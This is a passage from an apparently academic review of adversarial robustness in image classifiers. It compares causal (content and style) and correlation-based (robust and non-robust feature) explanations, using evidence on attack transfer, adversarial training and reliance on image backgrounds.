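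It is easy to see why people run the two distinctions together, because both concern the worst case. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that causality itself can be stated in terms of worst-case prediction risk. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) writes this risk, for a predictor $g$, as

$$\max_{P^\dagger \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P^\dagger}\big[\text{loss}(Y, g(X))\big]$$

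where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of distributions that the predictor may face. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the results of natural interventions, such as photographs from new places, causal features do well. If it contains the results of attacks, the formula describes adversarial training. The two problems have the same form, but a solution to one need not solve the other.

"Non-robust features" and "style features" would refer to the same features only if the fur and large-background cells were both empty in real data. The large-background cell isn't empty, because at the usual perturbation limit it includes the coloured blocks in Tang and colleagues' shape images, and trained networks also rely on large backgrounds in real photographs.

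The best evidence for the fur cell is indirect. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ask whether non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts or to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they trained networks on relabelled images in which mainly non-robust features predicted the labels. They then tested these networks on images that a robust network had filtered, in which only robust features should predict the class. A network that had learned only unrelated artefacts should do no better than chance on these images.

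| Labels in training | CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | CIFAR-10, filtered | ImageNet-9, ordinary test images | ImageNet-9, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Permuted | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

ImageNet-9 consists of small images of nine kinds of animal. The ranges cover filters from networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1/16 to 1. The permuted-label rows matter most because robust features that leak into the training set should lower the scores in those rows. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones.

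The CIFAR-10 margin over chance is only one to four points. The ImageNet-9 margin is wider, but chance is 11.1% only if the classes are about equally common or the network spreads its guesses evenly. The test also depends on the filter, and Crawford and colleagues found that filtering removes fewer fragile features than intended.

Even without these problems, the experiment would show only that fragile features belong to robust patterns, which need not be causal. For example, a blade of grass is a small part of a lawn, and a lawn can help predict a dog without being part of the dog. Springer and colleagues illustrate their claim with noses and whiskers, which makes a causal reading natural, but they did not separate animals from backgrounds. I still find it likely that the fur cell contains real features, since it would be strange if every fine detail that predicts a dog lay outside the dog.

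### When the outcome follows the feature

A recent theorem might seem to favour causal features whether or not they are robust. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) studies people who change their features to get a better decision, such as loan applicants. In its example, income affects repayment, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the bank does not observe. Each applicant can spend up to a fixed budget on changes.

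A simple case shows how a bank can benefit from using income alone. Suppose that an applicant repays if income plus a hidden factor $u$ is at least 0, where $u$ is 1 or −1 and income is measured from some reference level. Incomes from −1 up to 1 are then ambiguous, because repayment depends on $u$. The bank lends only to applicants with an income of at least 1, so at first it turns away some people who would have repaid. But if applicants can raise their income by 2 or more, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 1, gets the loan and repays it. Those who cannot reach 1 have incomes below −1 and would not have repaid. The bank therefore makes no mistakes, and this remains true if applicants can raise their income by even more.

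Góis and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that a continuous score decides the outcome, that the score never falls as the causal features improve, that a norm measures the size of a change, and that a change of limited size can outweigh the hidden factor. Under these assumptions, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once applicants have adapted, for every budget above some threshold. In their simulations, the best classifier gave less weight to the non-causal feature as the budget grew, and eventually none.

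They also consider outcomes that are partly random. In that case, a classifier trained before anyone adapts has a bounded loss after people adapt if it uses only causal features. The bound is the entropy of the hidden factor plus the uncertainty that remains in the outcome. A classifier that uses every feature has no such bound, because applicants can change the non-causal features without changing whether they repay.

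Both theorems assume that the outcome changes with the causal features, as when an applicant who earns more becomes more likely to repay. An attack on an image breaks this assumption because the label stays fixed. A classifier that uses $x_1$ is still right if $x_1$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1 and the label changes with it. But if an attacker makes the same change to a picture that still shows a cat, the classifier is wrong, and its loss is limited only by its confidence. The theorems therefore support relying on causal features when an attacker manipulates the background, where the lower row of the table fails, but not when the attacker changes the fur.

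### The direction between image and label

Causal direction, used so far to divide features into causal and non-causal, might also predict which tasks are vulnerable. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, contrast causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, with anticausal learning, which infers a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image. They argue that natural mechanisms tend to be smooth from cause to effect and to stay the same when the causes change. The inverse can be much less well behaved, so that a tiny change in the effect implies a completely different cause. They therefore expect adversarial examples in anticausal tasks. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that in causal tasks such examples should be impossible or at least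 harder to find.

A table of correlations cannot supply this forecast, because the same table fits either direction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes three ways to produce a set of labelled digits. Someone can give a writer a list of digits to draw, in which case the label causes the image. The writer can choose the digits and record each label alongside the image, so that both have a common cause. Or a person can look at existing images and label them, so that the image causes the label. All three can lead to the same statistical model. (The graph of Zhang and colleagues matches the common-cause arrangement, which Kilbertus and colleagues regard as similar in some ways to the anticausal one.)

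If the three arrangements produced exactly the same images and labels, the same training would produce equally vulnerable networks. Causal direction can therefore matter only if causal tasks tend to produce different data, such as labels that change less abruptly as the input changes. Anyone who had the data could measure that difference without knowing the causal direction. Knowing the direction allows us to make the forecast before seeing the data, which is still a genuine prediction.

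The same reasoning also predicts when extra unlabelled inputs can improve a classifier. If inputs cause labels, knowing which inputs are common should not help us learn how labels depend on them, so extra unlabelled inputs should not improve the classifier. They may improve it if labels cause inputs. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* reports that experiments have supported these predictions.

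There is much less evidence about adversarial examples. In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues knew of only one demonstration outside anticausal learning, an attack on a generative network, and they argued that it targeted the part of the network that infers causes from images. But researchers mostly attack recognition tasks, which are anticausal, so the lack of other examples is weak evidence of a link to anticausal learning.

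Standard image datasets may count against the hypothesis. People labelled CIFAR-10 by looking at the photographs, which resembles a setting where the image causes the label, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 are easy to attack. A defender could reply that the labellers were themselves inferring which object had caused the image. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* offers another possible defence in a footnote, which says that attacks may exploit a network's imperfect approximation of a causal mechanism. But every trained network is an approximation, so with this allowance the hypothesis rules out very little.

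The remaining evidence concerns classifiers that model how causes produce images. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude from a proof that an attacker cannot fool an idealised version of such a classifier. Given a perfect model of the mechanism and a finite list of causes, a program can try every cause until one reproduces the image exactly, or report that none does. The conclusion requires that causes with different labels never produce the same image. The one-pixel example violates this condition because $X = 0$ can come from either class. Kilbertus and colleagues assume uniqueness when they discuss inverse problems, but they do not state it in the proof.

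An exact match is also too strict for attacked images, because almost any perturbation would make the program reject the picture. The program would have to accept near matches, and it would then be secure only if images of different classes were far enough apart. If fur is the only feature, cats at 0.1 and dogs at −0.1 are 0.2 apart, so an attacker allowed a change of 0.2 can turn one exactly into the other. The protection comes from the distance between the classes, which the correlation account measures, and knowing the mechanism does not increase that distance.

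Generative classifiers have a mixed record in practice. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that earlier ones resisted attacks on handwritten digits and on a two-class version of CIFAR, but that those built on variational autoencoders classified fewer than half of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Researchers can now also build such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate far better images. Even so, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says that competitive models on the RobustBench leaderboard rely on adversarial training.

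A generative classifier that did beat them would not show that causal direction matters either, because it can learn $P(X \mid Y)$ and convert it to $P(Y \mid X)$ with Bayes' rule whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. Supporting the hypothesis would require comparing causal with anticausal tasks of similar difficulty under the same attack, and none of these papers reports such a comparison.

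## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

An attack transfers when an adversarial example made for one model, the source, fools a different model, the target. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can therefore develop attacks on a similar network. Transfer is also evidence about what two networks have in common, so it can be used to test the causal and correlation-based accounts.

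### What each account expects

Ilyas and colleagues expect attacks to transfer between models that use similar non-robust features, regardless of what those features represent. The causal account predicts that attacks should transfer between networks that learned the same association between style and label.

If someone changes which styles go with which labels in the target model's training data and leaves the content alone, both accounts predict that transfer will fall, but by different amounts.

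Fragile content, such as the fine texture of fur, still predicts the label in the new data, so the correlation account implies that some attacks that alter it will still transfer. Under the causal account, small perturbations don't change content, so almost no attacks should still transfer.

### Learning from perturbations and being fooled by them

Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction with the permuted-label set, in which each image is perturbed towards the next class and given that class's label. They made the perturbations with a ResNet-50, trained five architectures on the set, and scored each on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbations. The pattern held when they counted only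 attacks that produced the attacker's chosen class.

This prediction could have failed, because if perturbations fooled other networks for reasons unrelated to useful features, we would not expect the architectures that learn most from them to be the most vulnerable. But the comparison covers only five architectures, and a general resemblance to the ResNet-50 could make an architecture both learn more from the perturbations and be more vulnerable to them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, including ones that no attack would use. Some transfer may come from this similarity.

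Nakkiran started from the opposite end and built perturbations that do not transfer. He trained ten extra copies of a ResNet-18 from new random weights, and searched for a perturbation that lowers

$$L(f, x, y_{target}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the attacked network, the $f_i$ are the copies, $y$ is the correct label and $y_{target}$ is the attacker's class. The first term fools the attacked network, and the second keeps the copies correct. He then tested the perturbed images on freshly trained networks that had played no part in the search, and trained further networks on a permuted-label set made from such perturbations.

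| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks learned nothing correct from perturbations that did not transfer. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this new result falls on the trend line from the five architectures and strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features.

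The second term in Nakkiran's formula complicates this reading because it also adds evidence for the image's original class. When labels are permuted, a new network learns to associate that evidence with the shifted label, which could by itself explain an accuracy as low as 2.5%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction with random labels, which are unrelated to the original class and so remove this effect. Accuracy was 11.3%, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. The non-transferring perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing that predicts the class of real images.

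These experiments support the correlation account's prediction, which doesn't depend on any claim about causes. They don't count against the causal account, because the results would look the same if the useful patterns in the perturbations were all styles that predict the label.

### Separating shared features from flaws of one network

Crawford and colleagues turned this link into a measure for single images, based on the average output $\tilde f$ of their four retrained copies of the attacked network. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x_{adv}$, they compute

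$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is the average distance between predictions for ordinary images of the original class and of the attacker's class. A score of 1 means the attack changes the copies' output as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

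The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1. The middle column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
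| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At 1/255, where bugs dominate, about two-thirds of attacks on the ordinary network fail altogether. Adversarial training moves the whole pattern to larger perturbations.

Crawford and colleagues define their measure by transfer to retrained copies, so these proportions are not evidence that shared features cause transfer. Two of their other results are less circular. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly returned to the correct class. SAM also removed many bugs without making the shared features harder to change. The average perturbation needed to change them was about 0.013 per pixel with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial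 training. So bugs and non-robust features seem to be separate weaknesses with different remedies.

Neither account explains the bugs. For the remaining attacks, the measure doesn't support one account over the other, because it doesn't distinguish between features the copies share that come from fur and those that come from grass.

### Transfer between ways of training

The four copies shared a dataset, an architecture and a training method. Li and colleagues varied the method. Besides supervised learning, which trains on labels, they used three methods that train an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, without any labels:

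- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of one image similar outputs
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches
- diffusion models, which remove added noise

They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output, this time with labels.

Li and colleagues made their non-robust training images with the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used for their control set, with an ordinary network as the filter. They measured the relative usefulness of these features by dividing the accuracy a method reaches with them by the accuracy it reaches with the original images. They did the same for images filtered through a robust network.

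On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. There the non-robust features scored 0.645 in supervised learning, 0.141 in diffusion models and 0.074 in contrastive learning, while the robust ones scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. (At least one published figure is wrong, since the paper gives 0.134 as the lowest non-robust score.)

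Li and colleagues attacked each encoder together with its linear classifier, then tested those attacks on the other encoder-classifier pairs. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3. They transferred poorly between training methods, even when the supervised and contrastive networks had the same architecture. This is the researchers' other reason for calling non-robust features shortcuts of a learning paradigm, or training method.

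One objection is that the usefulness scores may be low because the encoders were trained without labels. In the non-robust set, the visible photograph is unrelated to the label, and only the faint pattern added by the perturbation predicts it. Training without labels does not reward an encoder for preserving this pattern, so the linear classifier may get little information about the label. The low scores would then be a result of the training method and would not show whether the pattern predicts labels in natural images.

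That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in the other direction. Li and colleagues made non-robust sets from the self-supervised encoders and gave them to supervised networks, which do use labels. When the sets started from random noise, features from contrastive learning led to 60.02% accuracy in contrastive learning but only 18.71% in supervised learning. The corresponding figures for features from diffusion models were 31.08% and 14.07%. When the contrastive set started from photographs, the gap narrowed to 41.80% against 22.18%.

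The poor transfer also depends partly on how the attack works. Perturbations that maximise the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which moves the encoder's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, lowered it to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%. Li and colleagues therefore accept that the division between paradigms is not absolute.

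The correlation account can accommodate a shortcut of this kind if it is amended. Engstrom and colleagues had already said in 2019 that only certain architectures might be able to learn some of these features. But training two models on the same data is no longer enough reason to expect transfer. Predicting it also requires knowing that the models were trained towards similar goals, or measuring directly whether they learn similar features, as was done in the test with five architectures.

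The causal account has more trouble explaining why the attacks didn't work across methods. All four methods used the same photographs, with the same contents and styles, and every linear classifier was trained on the same kind of labels. If a shared association between style and label were enough for attacks to transfer, they should have worked. The causal graph describes how images and labels arise but leaves out the training objective. A defender could say that encoders trained without labels discard the relevant styles, but the graph doesn't specify what an encoder keeps.

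"Shortcut" and "style" are also not interchangeable. Li and colleagues did not separate animals from backgrounds, and a supervised network could use the fine texture of fur as a shortcut just as it could use the texture of grass.

### Robust networks as sources of attacks

Experiments by Springer and colleagues suggested that non-robust features are often small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to. The researchers therefore predicted that attacks designed against a robust network should transfer better than attacks designed against an ordinary one. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to alter the larger pattern, which also alters the small parts that ordinary networks rely on. The researchers report that attacks designed against robust networks did transfer better, both when any error counted as success and when the attacker aimed for a particular class.

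Recent work supports part of this. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that attacks transfer better when they are crafted on adversarially trained models. Integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's output, showed that these models respond to whole objects more than to local textures or backgrounds. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks transfer well between robust classifiers, even ones with different architectures, but poorly whenever either network is ordinary. Between robust classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as the best specialised transfer attack in the comparison.

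The two papers agree about attacks made using one robust network and tried on another, but disagree about attacks made using robust networks and tried on ordinary ones. The degree of robustness may explain the difference. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) relates transfer to how smooth the source network's loss is around an image and how similar its gradients are to the target's. It suggests that the best balance between the two depends on the size of the attack. Strong adversarial training may make the loss smoother but the gradients less similar.

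*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly the source network prefers simple functions and found that the sources with the strongest preference produced the most effective transfer attacks. One exception suggested that greater robustness in the source can hurt transfer. Neither the correlation account nor the causal account includes smoothness or simplicity, so a difference in transfer between two sources need not reflect a difference in features.

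The evidence about whole objects is hard to reconcile with the content-and-style graph. If the most transferable attacks act on the animal and the less transferable ones act on local textures and backgrounds, the graph reverses the roles of content and style. Attribution maps are only indirect evidence of this, since they show where a network is sensitive but not what an attack changed there.

*StyLess* (2023) tries more directly to remove style from an attack. It observes that style features are usually less robust than content features, which fits the causal account. But it also reports that transfer improves significantly when the source network relies less on style. If attacks transferred because networks share style features, this change should have made transfer worse.

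This result is only suggestive, because the method and the causal graph use "style" differently. The method inserts a layer that normalises the network's internal activations for each image, which alters properties such as overall contrast, whereas style in the causal graph includes everything that affects the image but not its label. The method also attacks several altered versions of the source model at once, and that variety could improve transfer regardless of what the layers remove.

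### Transfer between datasets

If attacks depend on a dataset-specific association between style and label, they should not transfer to networks trained on unrelated images. Most experiments cannot test this because, as *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) points out, work on transfer usually assumes that the source and target networks share a dataset or at least a set of labels.

Attacks transfer between networks trained on related datasets. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) attacked a network that locates objects in photographs, then used the perturbations against a network with the same architecture but a different, related training set. The target's mean average precision, a standard score for this task, fell from 58.70% to 13.14%. Both accounts predict this transfer, because the two training sets contain similar scenes and so probably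 share most of their associations between backgrounds and objects.

*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) used less similar datasets. It took universal perturbations from networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and applied them to networks trained to recognise scenes in Places-205. Perturbations computed from training images quickly lost their effect, even when the architecture stayed the same. This fits a dataset-specific association, but also fits the correlation account equally well, because patterns that distinguish dog breeds need not help distinguish kitchens from beaches.

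The most striking result in the other direction comes from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which trained a generator of perturbations on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The generator then fooled ImageNet classifiers with success rates of up to about 99%, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10/255. Attacks may still need the target's own associations, however, because training a generator also requires a network to fool, and the images need not come from that network's training data. If the network had been trained on ImageNet, the generator could have learned ImageNet's patterns through the network's gradients. The result therefore shows that an attacker can do without photographs like the target's, but not that networks trained on unrelated data share their weaknesses.

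Clear evidence that attacks transfer between models trained on unrelated datasets would undermine any version of the causal account in which the harmful associations are accidents of how one dataset was collected. It would not refute the whole account, because its defenders could argue that some styles, such as lighting, go with certain labels almost everywhere. Defenders of the correlation account would need to find features that are useful and fragile in both datasets. They could check for these by training a network on perturbations from one dataset and testing it on images from the other.

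### The same animals with different backgrounds

Unrelated datasets differ in both content and style. To separate the causal account from the correlation-based one, an experiment has to change only how style is paired with label. Researchers could paste cut-out photographs of cats and dogs onto backgrounds with one of two textures, both faint enough that a small perturbation could turn one into the other. In the source network's training images, 90% of the cats would appear on one texture and 90% of the dogs on the other.

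The experimenters would then train three groups of target networks on new images of the same kinds of animals. The first group would get the same pairing of textures and animals, the second would get textures at random, and the third would get the reverse pairing. The experimenters would attack the source network and test the attacked images on every target.

A simplified case shows how the predictions differ. Two numbers describe each image, one for fur and one for background texture. Both are 0.1 in a typical cat picture and −0.1 in a typical dog picture, and an attacker can change each by 0.2. A target model trained with random textures ignores the texture number and classifies by fur. If the source model used both numbers, an attack on the cat picture changes both to −0.1, and the target classifies it as a dog. If the source used only the texture number, the attack leaves the fur number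 at 0.1, and the target still classifies the picture as a cat.

| Textures in the target's training data | Causal account: transfer through style only | Correlation account: transfer through any shared fragile feature |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairing | High | High |
| Random | Almost none | Lower, but substantial |
| Reversed | Almost none, and often more confidence in the right answer | Depends on the balance between fur and texture |

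The second row is decisive if the animals have useful fragile features, which the experimenters could check beforehand by repeating the permuted-label experiment with animals on plain backgrounds. If those features exist, substantial transfer to the networks trained with random textures would contradict the claim that small perturbations work only through style. Almost no transfer would count against the correlation account, which treats fragile fur and fragile grass alike. The causal prediction also depends on the arrow from content to label, because fur and texture could be equally useful and equally fragile in the source network's training data, and only that arrow distinguishes them.

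Several precautions would make the result easier to interpret. Attacking all the targets from one source would keep the source's smoothness and bias toward simplicity constant. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that a limit of 8/255 would leave few bugs. Each group would need many networks, because transfer may vary with the random starting weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured that variation using two source networks and 100 targets, all trained on CIFAR-10 and differing only in their starting weights. Lighting and pose also count as style, so the experimenters would have to balance them across the classes.

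Researchers have already carried out most of the steps this experiment needs. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) varied the strength of spurious correlations in training data and measured robustness. It describes the claim that attacks exploit such correlations as the prevailing argument. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) trained one classifier on data in which most images follow a non-causal correlation, used it to perturb images, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed images to test how it performs when the correlation changes. The remaining step is to train the source and target models on data with different spurious correlations and count how many attacks still work.

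## What adversarial training does to reliance on non-causal features

Adversarial training can also distinguish the two accounts, and much of the evidence already exists. If Zhang and colleagues are right that reliance on style makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce that reliance. The correlation account predicts a reduction only for fragile features. A small perturbation cannot reverse a large background, so a network may keep using the background. It may even rely on the background more, because attacks make fragile details of the animal unreliable.

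The causal forecast meets all three conditions for predicting more than the correlation account, though it could still be wrong. It rules out an outcome that the correlation account allows. It depends on a causal arrow, since an animal's shape and its background could be equally useful and equally robust. And Zhang and colleagues published their account in 2021, a year before the main results.

### Why robust training can favour the background

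In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi begin with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$:

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{opt} \rangle + W$$

The features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, $W$ is independent Gaussian noise, and $\theta^{opt}$ gives the true weight of each feature. The non-causal features have zero weight. They correlate with the causal ones but add no information about $Y$ once the causal ones are known.

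Suppose that a predictor uses weights $\theta$ and that an attacker can change the input by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. The attacker can then move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and will move it in whichever direction adds to the existing error. Averaging the squared error over the data gives

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$$

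where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack. If $\epsilon$ is zero, only the first term remains, and the best weights are $\theta^{opt}$, which ignore the non-causal features. With an attacker, the predictor also has to keep $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ small.

The penalty on a predictor's weights depends on the attack. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Against an $\ell_1$ attacker, who has a limited total change to distribute, it is the largest absolute weight. A predictor can reduce either penalty by spreading its weight over several correlated features. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, so spreading them does not reduce it.

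A small example shows the difference. Each image consists of two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. Both are 1 or −1. The shape always matches the label, while the background matches it in 90% of images. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a limit of 1.2 can change the shape from 1 to −0.2, so a classifier that uses only shape gets every attacked image wrong. For a classifier that adds the two numbers, the sum is 2 when both are 1. The attacker does best by lowering each number by about 0.85, which leaves the sum at about 0.3. This classifier gets 90% of attacked images right because it also uses the background.

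An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with the same limit can lower both numbers by 1.2, so adding the background does not help. But if the background were 3 or −3, this attacker could not flip its sign, and a classifier that used only the background would get 90% right.

With only two features, the closed form gives the exact condition under which the best predictor uses the non-causal one. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it does so only if the non-causal feature's size relative to the causal one, multiplied by the correlation between them, exceeds 1. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, any positive correlation is enough, unless the attack is so strong that the best predictor does not depend on the input.

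Moayeri and colleagues solved the model numerically with two causal and three non-causal features. As the attacker's limit grew, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training put a larger share of the squared weight on the non-causal features. In versions with more features, the share under $\ell_1$ training levelled off at the proportion of features that were non-causal. Under $\ell_\infty$ training, the non-causal features received weight only when they were scaled up. The researchers then changed the correlations at random, as might happen in photographs from a new place. This hurt predictors trained on all the features more than predictors restricted to the causal ones, even when the former had done better before the change.

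The derivation uses the features' covariances and regression weights but no causal arrows, so it extends the correlation account. It also explains why the choice of norm should matter.

Without an attacker, the model's best predictor gives the non-causal features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase their weight or leave it at zero. Real networks already use backgrounds after ordinary training, so the theorem shows that adversarial training can create reliance on non-causal features, but not that it must increase the reliance a network already has. The model also assumes unlimited data and puts causal and non-causal features in separate parts of the input, whereas in a photograph an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

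### Backgrounds in twenty ImageNet models

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on twenty adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five $\ell_2$ limits from 0.25 to 5 and five $\ell_\infty$ limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each with an ordinary network of the same architecture.

ImageNet-9 includes two sets of test images with replaced backgrounds. In one set, each new background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. The difference in a network's accuracy between the two sets, called the background gap, measures how much the network depends on the background matching the object.

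The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained only a new final layer on these images, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

They also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the resulting drops in accuracy, adjusting for how well each network tolerates noise in general. They did this on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand.

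| Test | $\ell_2$-trained networks | $\ell_\infty$-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger loss on mismatched backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls | No consistent fall |

The $\ell_2$ results contradict the prediction that robust networks rely less on style. The gaps grew almost steadily with the training limit $\epsilon$. The ResNet-50 trained at $\epsilon = 5$ lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background was randomised, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

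The $\ell_\infty$ results split almost evenly on both background tests, so they show neither a general increase in reliance on backgrounds nor the general decrease that the causal account predicts. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the two noise tests differ because non-causal features are smaller when there are a thousand classes, since a smaller change can make one background resemble that of another class. This fits their theory, but they did not measure the size of the features independently.

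The robust ResNet-50 trained at $\epsilon = 5$ scores 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, while the ordinary network scores 75.8%. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the robust networks' results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects at home, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the robust networks than for ordinary ones, but the ratio for ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole image, was about the same for both. The robust networks therefore had particular trouble when the setting or pose changed. The ObjectNet results do not separate the effects of background and viewpoint, but both are style in the content-and-style graph.

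A better control would be an ordinary network with equally low accuracy. A network that has lost fine details of the object may depend more on the object's surroundings for that reason alone. If so, the correlation account would still explain the result, because adversarial training removed those details.

Moayeri and colleagues found similar patterns in other architectures. A wider version of ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks at $\epsilon = 5$ had a background gap 50% larger than that of its ordinary counterpart. Some of the wider networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had smaller gaps than the ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not explain these decreases.

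### A non-causal colour that improves robustness

If non-causal correlations make networks vulnerable, adding one to the training data should make attacks easier. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising either the red or the green value of every pixel in an image by 0.25. They made most images from five of the classes redder and most from the other five greener. The proportion of images that followed this rule varied from 50%, where the added colour gives no information about the class, to 95%. They trained networks on these images with standard training and attacked them on test images with the same correlation.

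A stronger correlation raised accuracy on unmodified images, as an extra clue should. It raised accuracy under attack by more, and the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as on unmodified images. Making images brighter or darker instead of redder or greener had a similar effect.

The size of the colour shift explains this result. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Applied to one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, it has an $\ell_2$ length of 8, sixteen times the usual limit of 0.5. The colour is therefore a useful and robust feature, although it does not cause the label. Colour was also non-causal in Tang and colleagues' shape images, but their attacker could change it because the limit was 128/255. The same kind of correlation can help the attacker or the defender, depending on how large a change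 the attacker may make.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran a less artificial version of the experiment with ImageNet-9. They fine-tuned each network on images whose backgrounds matched the class and, separately, on images with random backgrounds, then tested it on images of the same kind. Predictive backgrounds raised accuracy in every case, and the gain was nearly always larger under adversarial attack.

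These experiments refute the general claim that non-causal correlations make a network easier to attack. They do not show that such correlations are safe to use, because they keep the correlation intact at test time, and a network that depends on colour will fail when the colours change.

### When $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, by Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026), identifies conditions under which $\ell_\infty$ perturbations make a classifier rely less on a non-causal feature. In its model, the causal feature always agrees with the label apart from Gaussian noise, while the non-causal feature agrees with the label in a proportion $\zeta$ of the training images. Each feature's separability measures how far apart its two groups of values are relative to the noise. One linear classifier generates the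 perturbations, and another learns from the perturbed data. The test data are unperturbed, and the non-causal feature no longer predicts the label in them.

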